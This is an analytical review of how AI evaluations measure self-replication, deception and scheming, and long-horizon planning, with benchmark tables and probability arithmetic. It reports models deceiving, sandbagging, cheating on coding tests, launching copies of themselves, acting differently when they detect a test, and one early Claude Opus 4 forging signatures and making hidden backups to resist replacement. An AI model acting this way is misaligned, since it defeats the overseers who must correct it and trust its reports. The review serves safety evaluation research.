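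The identity check, for example, requires a convincing picture of a person and a matching document, and AISI expected newer image generators to improve the results substantially. A model could start passing it after gaining that one skill, even if the longest task it can complete stays the same. Setting up a robust network of copies from scratch is closer to a test of depth, since the agent has to get many connected parts working and keep them working.

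The pass mark was also lenient. If a model's attempts at a task are independent, it needs a success rate of only 6.7% per attempt to reach a pass@10 of 50%. If a project needed all 15 families, and the model had exactly a 50% chance of passing each one within ten tries, it would complete the project about once in 33,000 times. The actual scores were higher than 50%, some perhaps much higher, but the number of families above the mark doesn't show how far above it they were.

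### Progress since RepliBench

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, because the tests are simplified and a model would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

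The score that rose from 5% to 60% is an average. A model could reach 60% by doing moderately well at every step, or by excelling at the early steps while being unable to complete a later one. The second kind of model would be no closer to completing the chain than one with a much lower average and the same weak step. The five best models did well at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to set up copies and keep access to the machines.

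More recent evidence suggests that models have become better at completing chains. In its December 2025 report, AISI described a simulated network attack with nine stages and published results for the first three. Success rates were low on the second and third. By spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. This may not be the same simulation as the one in the report, and a network attack requires only some of the skills needed for replication.

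METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. Such a deployment would probably need fewer skills than replication across the internet, because the agents would already be working on the company's computers. CSIS reports that some frontier models also acted outside their test environments in 2026, although this doesn't show that they could sustain copies of themselves.

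### Whether efficiency matters more than capability

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) used a smaller benchmark. It gave eight models five tasks each, ranging from copying a file to leaving a copy in a neighbouring test environment, and the models passed 26 of the 40. The paper reached the unusual conclusion that efficiency, more than raw capability alone, decided how well the models replicated.

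This conclusion largely follows from how SOCK calculates its score. For each task, it multiplies several factors, including success, speed, stealth and quality of reasoning, and applies a penalty for using too many resources. A failed task can still earn up to half the credit for success if the model made enough progress. The overall score is the geometric mean across the five tasks, so one or two very slow successes can lower it sharply.

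| Model | Tasks passed | SOCK score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 52.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 52.76 |
| GLM-4.5 | 5 | 45.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 34.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 34.81 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 32.52 |
| Grok 4 | 3 | 7.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 7.58 |

The correlation between a model's score and the number of tasks it passed is about −0.05. One model that passed two of the five tasks tied for the highest score, and one that passed all five had the lowest. The number of tasks passed is the better guide to whether a model can replicate at all.

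Efficiency could still matter outside the laboratory. A system that spends more on computing than it can earn will eventually run out of money, and a slow one gives defenders more time to react. SOCK can't test whether a system would run out of money because it leaves out acquiring money and computing power. It also stops after one copy per task.

### The arithmetic of required steps

Suppose replication takes twenty necessary steps, and success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at another. The chance of completing the chain is then the product of the twenty success rates. If every rate is 0.95, the system completes the chain 36% of the time, which rises to 82% if every rate is 0.99. Errors compound the same way within a single long task, but the steps of replication call for different skills, so their success rates can vary much more.

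That makes the average misleading. A system that always succeeds at nineteen steps and never at the twentieth averages 95% but never replicates. A system that succeeds 99% of the time at each of the nineteen steps and 20% of the time at the twentieth also averages 95%, but finishes 17% of the time. Doubling its success rate at the weak step would double its chance of finishing, while making one of the other steps perfect would raise that chance by only about 1% in relative terms.

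*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes combining the success rates of subtasks into "an effective estimation of the model's self-replication capability". Averaging the rates is wrong, for the reason just given. Multiplying them is better, but it assumes that the steps are independent and that there is only one route to the goal. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

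| How the twenty steps relate | Chance of finishing at 95% per step | Chance of finishing at 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, one route, one try at each step | 36% | 82% |
| Four groups of five, where each group succeeds or fails as a whole | 81% | 96% |
| All twenty succeed or fail together | 95% | 99% |
| No two steps ever fail in the same run | 0% | 80% |
| Independent, with two separate routes of twenty steps | 59% | 97% |
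| Independent, with two tries at each step | 95% | 99.8% |

### When the steps depend on one another

Steps that draw on the same skill tend to succeed or fail together. If a model is good at using a command line, it will probably manage every step that needs one. This raises the chance of completing the chain above the product of the steps' individual success probabilities, as in the second and third rows of the table. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case in which one hidden condition decides every attempt. If the condition holds with probability r, a chain of two steps succeeds with probability r rather than r².

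Dependence between steps can also lower the agent's chance of success. An early mistake may alert a defender, or earlier steps may fill the agent's memory with irrelevant text and leave the new machines in a confusing state. In the worst case, no two steps fail in the same run. If each of twenty steps succeeds 95% of the time, the 5% failure rates then add up to 100%, so every run could fail at some step.

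The table also shows that these assumptions matter less when each step is more reliable. At 95% per step, the chance that a single attempt at one route succeeds could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. At 99%, it is between 80% and 99%. Evaluators can rely on this narrower range only if they measured the per-step rates in situations that an agent would reach by itself, but in component tests they usually prepare the starting point themselves.

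### When there is more than one route

A model may not need every step in the chain, because the steps it needs depend on its circumstances as well as its skills. A model with public weights doesn't have to steal them, because anyone can download them. A system with a human accomplice may not have to pass an identity check, which AISI described as a barrier for models without human help. For these systems, failing one of RepliBench's task families would be weaker evidence of safety.

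In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) measured how much alternative routes can distort an estimate. They used ten multi-step tasks involving the command line, programming and logic, none of them about replication. For each task, they ran an agent 100 times from start to finish, and 100 times on each milestone with the earlier ones already completed. They then multiplied the milestone success rates and compared the product with the success rate of the full runs.

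When Højmark and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in the set order, the product was a good estimate. The actual rate was outside its 97.5% interval for only one of the ten tasks. When they judged runs only by the final answer, the product was consistently too low, and the actual rate was outside the interval for seven tasks. Agents had reached the answer by skipping or reordering milestones, even though the tasks were chosen for their strong natural order.

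An evaluator who multiplied the rates would have underestimated the agents' capabilities, which is more dangerous than overestimating them. The models date from 2024, but the explanation doesn't depend on them. A more capable agent would presumably find more alternative routes, which would make the underestimate larger.

AISI claims only that, under the model of replication in its fault tree, a system that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate. That inference is reasonable if the tree includes every realistic route to replication, and it becomes weaker each time someone finds a route the tree left out.

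### What a failure costs the agent

The chance of completing a chain also depends on what happens after a failure. An agent that has opened an account can usually keep it when a later step goes wrong. But if a defender notices the failure and shuts everything down, the agent has to start again. Suppose each of twenty steps succeeds half the time. An agent that keeps its progress needs 40 attempts on average to finish, while one that starts over after every failure needs about 2.1 million.

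Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this idea to a published test of self-proliferation. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had divided a task into four milestones and started two Gemini 1.0 models ten times at each milestone. Both models failed every unguided run on that task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many tries at individual milestones an agent with this record could make while its chance of finishing the task stayed below 1%, with 97.5% confidence.

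The answer is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps each milestone it passes, so the same forty failures support very different conclusions about risk. Both figures also assume that no alternative route exists and that the agent succeeds at least as often from prepared starting points as it would in practice, which the test didn't check.

Whether breadth or depth matters more depends on whether an agent can recover from failure. An agent that can save its progress and try again unnoticed needs some ability at every required step, but it doesn't need to be reliable over the whole chain, so breadth across the required skills matters most. If one failure ends the attempt, depth matters much more, because the agent has to get through a long sequence without a serious mistake.

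### Tests of the whole chain

Uuk and colleagues describe RepliBench as a test of breadth and a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues as a test of depth, because the latter used fewer tasks that combined several steps. They judged autonomous replication by the models tested to be "weakly implausible" based on the evidence from RepliBench, but "weakly plausible" based on the evidence from Pan and colleagues.

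The disagreement may have less to do with breadth and depth than it appears. Pan and colleagues reported a 70% success rate for one model, but they gave it access to the target machine from the start. That access removed obstacles that RepliBench included, such as obtaining resources and passing an identity check. The model could have done better because it needed fewer skills, even if both studies had measured depth in the same way. Neither study showed a system sustaining itself through a realistic series of obstacles.

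In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested a longer chain in a controlled setting. The models were mostly good at the first half, but their success rates on the whole chain ranged from 0% to 81%, excluding refusals. Success in the first half was therefore a poor predictor of success overall. The chain still left out earning money and staying hidden from defenders.

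An agent can do worse on a full task than its results on the component tasks suggest, for several reasons. A component test starts from a clean state, but in a full run the agent has to recognise when each step is finished, carry the right information forward and work with whatever earlier steps left behind. It also has to notice mistakes whose effects appear only later. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures this gap on tasks such as building a tower from blocks of uncertain height. It measures an agent's ability at each subtask, predicts how well the agent would do on the whole task if it fully used those abilities, and compares the prediction with its actual performance. A shortfall can mean that the agent has the necessary skills but doesn't fully use them in the full task.

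### General capability and replication

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) comes closest to testing whether a broad score predicts replication. The lab had 21 configurations of 18 models keep an online service responsive as demand rose. The instructions didn't mention replication, but an agent could solve the problem by launching copies of itself. The lab ran each configuration ten times and recorded whether the agent checked the service, decided to expand, launched a copy and restored the service.

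The lab found no simple relationship between general capability and risk, but its risk score also counts how many copies an agent made beyond what the task needed. In the published results, general capability has a clearer relationship with the share of trials in which an agent launched at least one copy. That share has a correlation of about 0.63 with the plain average of the eleven general benchmarks and about 0.45 with GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks with tools.

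This is weak evidence that a broad average predicts replication better than a test closer to depth. Twenty-one configurations are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.63 from one of 0.45, and an average of eleven tests is less noisy than a single test. The result also depends heavily on three models that never launched a copy. Without them, the correlation with the general average falls to about 0.28. One of the three, Llama 3.3 70B, completed the first two steps in every trial and the third in none. Its average score was within about one point of Llama 3.1 405B's, yet Llama 3.1 405B launched copies in 80% of trials.

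The results also don't separate willingness from ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same skills throughout, but it launched copies in every standard trial and in none after the lab told it not to use or interfere with the cluster's resources.

### Breadth, depth and the required skills

The case for breadth is that replication requires a system to overcome several kinds of obstacles. In RepliBench, the models were good at renting machines but could not pass the identity check, and more practice at long software tasks would probably not have fixed that. A long time horizon on technical work can't show that a system has every type of skill replication requires.

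General breadth is a crude measure of this, though. A model doesn't need to write poetry or diagnose diseases to copy itself, and learning to do so would increase its breadth without making replication more likely. Counting only the skills that replication requires, which might be called required breadth, would be more informative. An evaluator could list the realistic routes to replication, find the step on each that the model is worst at, and pay most attention to the route where the model does best on that step. This also keeps the evaluator from treating one failed test as proof of safety when another route doesn't involve the failed step.

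Required breadth has its own weaknesses, since it depends on which skills the evaluator lists and doesn't capture what happens between the steps. The models Air and colleagues tested differed much more over the whole chain than in its first half, which suggests that an evaluator also needs some measure of depth. Depth probably matters most for persistence, because a system that has copied itself must keep solving new problems for as long as it survives.

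For a first screening, required breadth seems the best of the three measures. If the list of routes is complete, a system with no workable route is unlikely to replicate, however long its time horizon. Once a system can do every step on some route, its reliability over the whole chain becomes more useful to know, especially if defenders would notice a failure. This argument is based on how the chain works, and the published scores don't yet confirm it. The studies used different models and set different obstacles, so evaluators can't pool their results to compare the predictors. That would take a fair test like the one described in the previous section, with the share of full chains completed as the danger score.

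Such comparisons may become harder to make from public results. Air and colleagues report that OpenAI has moved self-replication to a research category that does not affect its release decisions, and that Anthropic's 2026 policy dropped it from the thresholds for one of its main safeguard levels. Developers therefore have less reason to run these tests before a release, even as scores rise.

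## Deception: ability, willingness and the length of the interaction

Replication depends on skills that a system may simply lack, such as passing an identity check. Deception often has no such barrier, because any model that can write a true sentence can also write a false one. How often a model deceives people therefore depends on its propensity as well as its capability:

$$P(\text{someone is deceived}) = P(\text{the system tries}) \times P(\text{it succeeds} \mid \text{it tries})$$

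Breadth and depth describe what a system can do, so they should mainly affect how often its attempts to deceive succeed. Most deception benchmarks measure how often a model tries. Suppose one model tries to deceive in 60% of cases and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, while another tries in 5% of cases and succeeds in 90% of them. The first model deceives someone in 6% of cases and the second in 4.5%, but the first would score twelve times higher on a benchmark that counts attempts.

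### The abilities that deception requires

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey, groups the abilities needed for deception into perceiving, planning and performing. Perceiving includes modelling what other people believe. It also includes situational awareness, the ability to use information about oneself and one's circumstances, such as whether one is being tested. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that beliefs matter because a deceiver has to make someone else's false belief a step in its own plan. GPT-4 could do this in experiments, while an older GPT-3 model failed even in simple scenarios. In Hoodwinked, a game in which players try to identify a killer among them, killers controlled by GPT-4 got away more often than those controlled by smaller models.

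Reasoning about beliefs is easier when answering a question than when acting as an agent. Apollo Research, which tests models for developers before release, found in August 2024 that GPT-4o was good at the first but weak at the second. Four months later, it found that OpenAI's o1 was capable of basic scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what the developer or user wants. By February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex had near-perfect scores on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research and outperformed the human baselines, according to Apollo's list of findings, *Scheming research*.

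In 2025 Phuong and colleagues tested models for stealth and situational awareness. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as probing abilities relevant to scheming, which is less than a full test of scheming. Uuk and colleagues rated strategic deception "weakly plausible" based on seven assessments. The only assessment that counted against it came from a 2025 study in which leading models largely failed to deceive consistently by stealth. Such results are probably out of date, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes leading models as starting to show situational awareness reliably.

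General capability therefore seems a reasonable guide to whether a model can deceive. These results don't show whether breadth or depth is responsible, because newer models have more of both.

### Whether more capable models scheme more

Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) compared models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in situations where scheming would help them reach a goal. In one setting the model received only the goal, such as promoting renewable energy, while in another the instructions also said strongly that nothing else mattered. More capable models schemed more on average in both settings, but the results varied widely. In several cases a more capable model schemed significantly more than an older one on some tasks and significantly less on others.

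Apollo designed the strong nudge to override a model's own inclinations, so that only ability would matter, but later concluded that this had not worked. A model that schemes 70% of the time may be no better at scheming than one that schemes 30% of the time, because they may differ only in willingness.

A comparison of two versions of Claude Opus 4 supports that reading. Without the nudge, the released version schemed about half as often as an earlier version that Apollo had tested before release, but with the nudge there was no significant difference. Apollo did not measure breadth or depth, though the two versions were presumably similar in both, so a single score for breadth or depth would probably not have shown the drop in scheming.

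Apollo Research's findings on OpenAI's 2026 models also suggest that ability can be very high while willingness stays low. A month after reporting near-perfect sabotage scores for GPT-5.3-Codex, Apollo found that GPT-5.4 had low rates of covert deception, sabotage and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), comparable to those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2. In July 2026, it found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. The GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol findings are one-line summaries that don't give the actual rates.

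Some tests can't show any relationship with capability because hardly any model schemes in them. Elstner, summarising a 2026 study by Hopman and colleagues on the Alignment Forum, reports that scheming was near zero in four realistic settings. The only exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed at a rate of 3% in one setting. Prompts written to encourage scheming could produce high rates, but text taken from the instructions of real agent products rarely did.

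In other tests, the rates span almost the whole scale. *Four Bridges* (2026) uses a game in which one agent knows more than the others about which rooms contain food and which one is deadly. The informed agent deceived the others in 6% of runs when it was GPT-5.6 Terra and in every run when it was Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Grok 4.6. Rates ranged from 6% to 90% among GPT models and from 59% to 100% among Claude models, so even a model's developer was a poor predictor of how often it deceived.

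The game also shows why attempts at deception and successes should be counted separately. The informed agent ended up alone in a food room in 91% of runs, and this share was similar whether or not it had been honest, so deceiving the others seems to have gained it almost nothing.

### DecepEval: similar capability, different deception rates

The most detailed recent comparison comes from Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*. They wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks set in 28 professional fields. Both versions in a pair contain the same facts, tools and files, but one adds a reason or an opening to deceive:

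- pressure, such as a warning that missing a deadline could lead to replacement
- an incentive, such as a better ranking
- an opportunity, such as a system that doesn't check the agent's claims
- a conflict, such as an order to preserve a conclusion that new evidence contradicts

The tasks belong to three families. In tool use, the agent has to report what its tools did, including any failures. In coding, it can cheat on the tests instead of solving the problem. In long-horizon tasks, it has to keep an accurate account of its work as new facts arrive. Claude Fable 5 classified each run as deceptive or not, and its verdicts matched the combined verdict of human annotators in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

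The table gives the share of deceptive runs, first in the neutral version and then in the version with an inducement.

| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19.1% → 78.4% | 7.2% → 43.5% | 50.5% → 98.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8% → 80.6% | 4.3% → 21.9% | 21.7% → 99.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.5% → 45.5% | 11.1% → 27.3% | 5.5% → 84.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2% → 36.8% | 1.6% → 31.7% | 1.5% → 47.8% |
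| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.1% → 66.6% | 13.2% → 28.0% | 54.7% → 97.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.1% → 36.2% | 22.2% → 68.1% | 53.1% → 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% → 36.0% | 20.4% → 64.4% | 58.3% → 83.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% → 54.8% | 4.9% → 40.1% | 3.1% → 99.6% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 4.9% → 27.1% | 2.2% → 10.7% | 33.1% → 94.0% |

Xu, Yu and colleagues then compared these rates with each model's score on a separate benchmark for the same kind of work. In tool use, more capable models generally deceived less when given an inducement, but in coding they tended to deceive slightly more, so a single capability score can't predict both patterns.

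In the long-horizon family, five of the nine models deceived at least 94% of the time when given an inducement. This is a ceiling effect, meaning that most models are too close to the test's maximum for it to distinguish between them. The deception rates of GLM 5.3-Flash and Grok 4.5 differ by less than six percentage points, but their odds of deceiving differ by a factor of about 18 (roughly 16 to 1 and 277 to 1). Any correlation with capability would depend mostly on the few models below the ceiling, especially GPT-5.6 Sol.

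Models with similar capabilities can deceive at very different rates. GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol have similar scores on the long-horizon capability benchmark, but their induced deception rates are 94% and 48%. Claude models also deceived more than GPT models with similar coding ability. Training presumably explains these differences, since it can change how a model handles a failure without changing how long a task it can complete.

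The neutral long-horizon rates range from 1.5% to 58.3%, far from the ceiling, so a milder inducement might separate the models better. Long tasks don't always bring more deception, as only five of the nine models had their highest neutral rate in the long-horizon family. The families also differ in more than length. Coding tasks come with tests that can expose a false claim, while checking a long-horizon report means piecing together evidence from many steps.

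In an experiment with Claude Opus 5, the model's willingness to deceive changed greatly while its ability stayed fixed. With an incentive alone, the model deceived in 58.7% of a set of tool-use tasks. When the researchers added pressure, conflict and opportunity, the rate fell to 19.3% and explicit refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The researchers suggest that so many inducements at once made the manipulation obvious.

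### LH-Deception: why longer runs contain more deception

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a strong relationship between deception and the length of the interaction. Eleven models each worked through the same 14 business consulting tasks, such as analysing user research and planning a product launch. A supervisor model judged each attempt and could ask for up to three per task. About half the tasks came with a disruptive event, such as investors threatening to withdraw funding. A separate model then read the whole record and marked each round as deceptive or not.

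The share of deceptive rounds ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. Across the eleven models, this share had a correlation of 0.72 with the number of rounds a model needed. The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.21 to 0.92, because there are so few models.

Every model had the same tasks, so a longer run means that the supervisor rejected more of the model's attempts. This result therefore doesn't show that systems capable of longer work deceive more. Xu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle to satisfy the supervisor and resort to deception under the pressure. If they are right, a longer run indicates a lack of skill, and a model with more depth would tend to have a shorter run and deceive less.

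Some evidence supports part of the explanation. When the researchers varied the pressure, DeepSeek V3.1's deception rate rose from 21% under the lowest pressure to 48% under the highest. GPT-4o's rate rose and then fell, but its margins of error were too wide to establish a pattern.

Deception could also cause the extra rounds, rather than the other way around, because the supervisor is instructed to fail work when it discovers serious deception. Suppose two models do equally good work on all 14 tasks, but one misrepresents its sources in all three attempts at seven of them. The honest model finishes in 14 rounds, while the other needs 28, of which 21 (75%) are deceptive. Length and deception would then be strongly correlated even though the two models had the same skill.

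The rules for judging deception add to the difficulty because the judge counts using outside information without labelling it as falsification. A model that handles its sources carelessly could therefore be both rejected and marked as deceptive more often. But the instructions also require a plausible intent to mislead, and the judge agreed substantially with human experts on 155 rounds (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

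Lack of skill can't fully explain the deception either. The supervisor was about equally satisfied with the work of gpt-oss-120b (0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1) and Claude Sonnet 4 (0.38), yet gpt-oss-120b deceived in 76% of rounds and Claude Sonnet 4 in 21%. To test whether length itself matters, researchers would have to give the same models longer and shorter streams of tasks, with a supervisor whose decision to ask for another attempt didn't depend on the model's honesty.

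### Inferring deception when nobody supplies a motive

Both of those studies gave the model a reason to deceive. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) looked for deception in puzzles that offer no obvious reason for it. Each puzzle lists who can contact whom and asks whether one person can reach another through a chain of contacts. The chain is complete in half the puzzles and missing one link in the rest. The puzzles involve 3 to 80 people. The study tested 16 models with 1,000 questions of each kind at each size.

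It infers deception from two scores. The first, ρ, compares accuracy on complete and broken chains:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{2}\log\left(\frac{p_{\text{complete}}}{p_{\text{broken}}}\cdot\frac{p'_{\text{complete}}}{p'_{\text{broken}}}\right)$$

Here p is the share of correct answers to the normal question, and p′ is the share when the question asks whether the person *cannot* be reached. Combining the two cancels out any preference the model has for answering "yes" or "no". A score well above zero means the model tends to invent links, and one well below zero means it tends to overlook them. Wu and colleagues interpret a score far from zero in either direction as a sign of a hidden aim.

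The second score, δ, uses a follow-up question about a shorter stretch of the same broken chain. It is the chance that the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right, averaged over the two wordings. The idea is that the model's answer to the short, easier question shows what it "believes", so contradicting that answer on the long question suggests a lie. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither score proves deception on its own, but they regard high values of both as strong evidence. For most models, both scores rose as the puzzles got larger.

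But a model with no hidden aim could also score high on both because of limited skill and a habit of guessing in one direction. Suppose it can follow short chains but not long ones, and when it loses track it guesses nine times in ten that the chain is complete. It would be right on 90% of complete long chains and 10% of broken ones, which gives a ρ of 2.2 using natural logarithms. If it got 95% of the short follow-ups right, δ would be about 0.86.

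The signs appeared at 20 people in stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, but at only 5 people in the weaker phi-4, which also fits this explanation. The scores may mark the size at which each model can no longer solve the problem. When the researchers told two models that they expected a path to exist, ρ moved towards inventing links but δ hardly changed. If δ measured willingness to deceive, this prompt should have raised it, because it gave the models a reason to please the user.

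Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, similarly argues that an answer to a later, easier question shows what the model favours at that point, which may differ from what it favoured when it answered the harder one. The puzzle study also does not show that misleading the user would have achieved anything for the model. The puzzles are weak evidence that models deceive, though they are good evidence that models make systematic errors on long chains of dependent steps.

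### Whose motive a test reveals

Shkolnikov argues more broadly that an ability shown under instruction is no evidence of an independent motive. In an experiment by Hagendorff, for example, the prompt gives the model a goal, and deception is the way to achieve it. A deceptive answer shows that the model can work out a deceptive plan, but not that it would have adopted that goal without the prompt.

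To look at what drives such answers, Shkolnikov tested Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B in a simulated trading firm. The model plays a trader who has used inside information and must report to a manager. Gemma's preference for hiding the source was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't already know it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The models were therefore responding to whether the report could mislead the manager, whereas random errors would not depend on what the manager knew. The effect depended heavily on how the question was worded, falling to 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen under negative wording.

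Another comparison tested the effect of giving the model a tactic as well as a goal. One prompt told the model to protect its gains and explained that admitting the source would mean losing them. A second prompt added the tactic of presenting the trade as the result of public analysis, which raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. A test that supplies the tactic therefore overstates how often these two models would choose to conceal when given only a goal and a reason.

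Ruan and colleagues varied the same ingredients across 400 scenarios and found that an explicit long-term goal increased scheming the most. They kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed, so their rates don't measure how common scheming is in ordinary use. Most of the deception studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed also relied on prompts that asked for deception or strongly guided the model towards it.

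Shkolnikov's standard for an independent motive is very hard to meet, because any behaviour could have come from training. For a safety decision, where a behaviour came from matters less than how it generalises. If a model learned in training to hide failures, and does so under many ordinary prompts, that tendency is dangerous even if it isn't the model's "own" in Shkolnikov's sense. Tests that give the model a goal are still useful for judging misuse, since a fraudster would give it one too.

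### When a model recognises the test

Situational awareness can help a system deceive, but it can also lower the deception rate that evaluators measure. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models appear to become more situationally aware as they become more capable, and that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

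Suppose a model deceives in 40% of the situations it treats as real and 10% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises one in ten tests, its measured deception rate is 37%. If a later version behaves the same way but recognises six in ten, its measured rate is 22%. The later version would look more honest although its behaviour in real use hadn't changed.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 4.7 said it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. Apollo said in May 2026 that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of awareness of being tested that it had observed. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, OpenAI warns that growing situational awareness may have affected the apparent success of its training against scheming.

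The size of the distortion is uncertain. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models which mention being tested often behave more safely. But it also cites an experiment in which adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Counting remarks also misses any awareness that a model doesn't express. Until evaluators can measure the distortion better, a flat or falling deception rate in more capable models is only weak evidence that they have become more honest.

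### Whether breadth makes a better deceiver

One argument for breadth as a predictor is that a convincing lie has to fit its setting. To mislead an auditor, a system needs to know which records auditors check, and to mislead a doctor, it needs to know which symptoms would seem odd together. A broader system could deceive more kinds of people and would have more ways to gain from it.

This is plausible for ability, but the benchmarks hardly test it because they mostly record whether a model made a false claim, not whether anyone believed it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks. All of them tested fabrication, 18% tested omission, and only three touched on true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. Knowledge of a field probably helps most with framing, since the deceiver has to predict what the listener will infer. If more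 capable models moved from crude lies to misleading truths, their scores on most of these benchmarks would improve.

Breadth could also make deception less frequent, because a system that can do a task has no failure to hide. This may be why more capable models deceived less in *DecepEval*'s tool-use tasks. The differences between fields in that benchmark seem to depend more on how easily claims can be checked. The rate of induced deception exceeded 70% in medicine, law and finance but was 37% in software engineering, where running the code can expose a false claim.

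The relevant measure for a particular scheme is again the breadth it requires. Deceiving a bank's staff, for example, requires understanding banking and the people who work there.

### Whether sustained deception is a long task

The corresponding argument for depth is that maintaining a lie can be a long task. The deceiver must remember what it told each person, keep new statements consistent with the false story and repair the story when new facts appear. The risk of exposure compounds, as errors do in any long task. If each later exchange has a 2% chance of exposing the lie, the lie has a 36% chance of surviving 50 exchanges and only a 2% chance of surviving 200.

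An early version of Claude Opus 4 was very willing to deceive but lacked the skill to match. In one of Apollo Research's tests, it forged a legal commitment with fake signatures, made hidden backups and wrote scripts to restore its preferred settings after it was replaced. Apollo judged that the plan would probably have failed even in the simplified test environment, partly because the model had set up the scheduled job incorrectly. A more reliable agent with the same inclinations would have been more dangerous.

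Some deception takes only a moment, though. GPT-4 once claimed to have a vision impairment so that a person would help it with a CAPTCHA, and the lie had to last only until the person agreed. A false report that nobody checks doesn't require further lies either. Depth matters much more when a deceiver has to keep its story consistent for people who compare its statements over time.

The amount of the record an overseer sees also affects how much deception they find. Xu, Zhang and colleagues had a judge assess four models' rounds one at a time, and then again with access to the whole history. With the whole history, the judge found more deception in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points and by nearly 13 for GPT-4o. A short audit can therefore miss deception that takes several rounds to become visible.

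None of these studies measured how long a lie lasts before an attentive overseer catches it. An evaluator could measure this by instructing models to maintain the same false story and counting the exchanges before a checker with the full record finds a contradiction. Because every model would follow the same instruction, differences in willingness would matter less, except where a model refused. The evaluator could then compare the results with breadth and depth scores from unrelated tasks that don't involve deception. Willingness would need a separate test that omits the instruction and uses mild incentives to lie, so that the rate of lying stays away from both zero and 100%.

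## Long-horizon planning: does skill at one long task carry over to others?

The useful question is whether depth in one domain predicts depth in another. A model that can complete some ten-hour software tasks will probably complete others, but this prediction is almost circular and doesn't show whether the model could run a business or keep up a fraud for several weeks.

Depth could carry over in full, so that a model with a ten-hour horizon in software has a horizon of about ten hours in every domain. It could carry over only as a ranking, so that the model with the longest horizon in software also has the longest in office work, even if that is only ten minutes. Or horizons could grow at the same speed in every domain as new models come out. Most of the published evidence concerns speed of growth, which is little help in judging a particular model.

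### Horizons in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, estimated horizons from existing scores on nine benchmarks. Where a benchmark reported results for single tasks or groups of tasks, METR fitted its usual curve of success against human time, with a correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Some benchmarks reported only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope of the curve. For those, METR used the average slope from its own software tasks, about 0.6, which means the odds of failure rise by a factor of 1.8 each time a task doubles in length.

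The borrowed slope matters little when a model scores near 50%, but it can cause large errors when the score is far from 50%. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person two minutes and a model solves 45% of them. A slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of 95 seconds, and a slope of 0.3 gives 75 seconds. If the model solves only 10%, the horizons become 9.5 seconds and less than one second, respectively.

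| Domain | Benchmarks | Horizon of the best models | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests and science questions | METR's own tasks, LiveCodeBench, MATH, Mock AIME, GPQA | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubles every 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla's driving data | Not comparable, as METR used a different method | Doubles about every 20 months |
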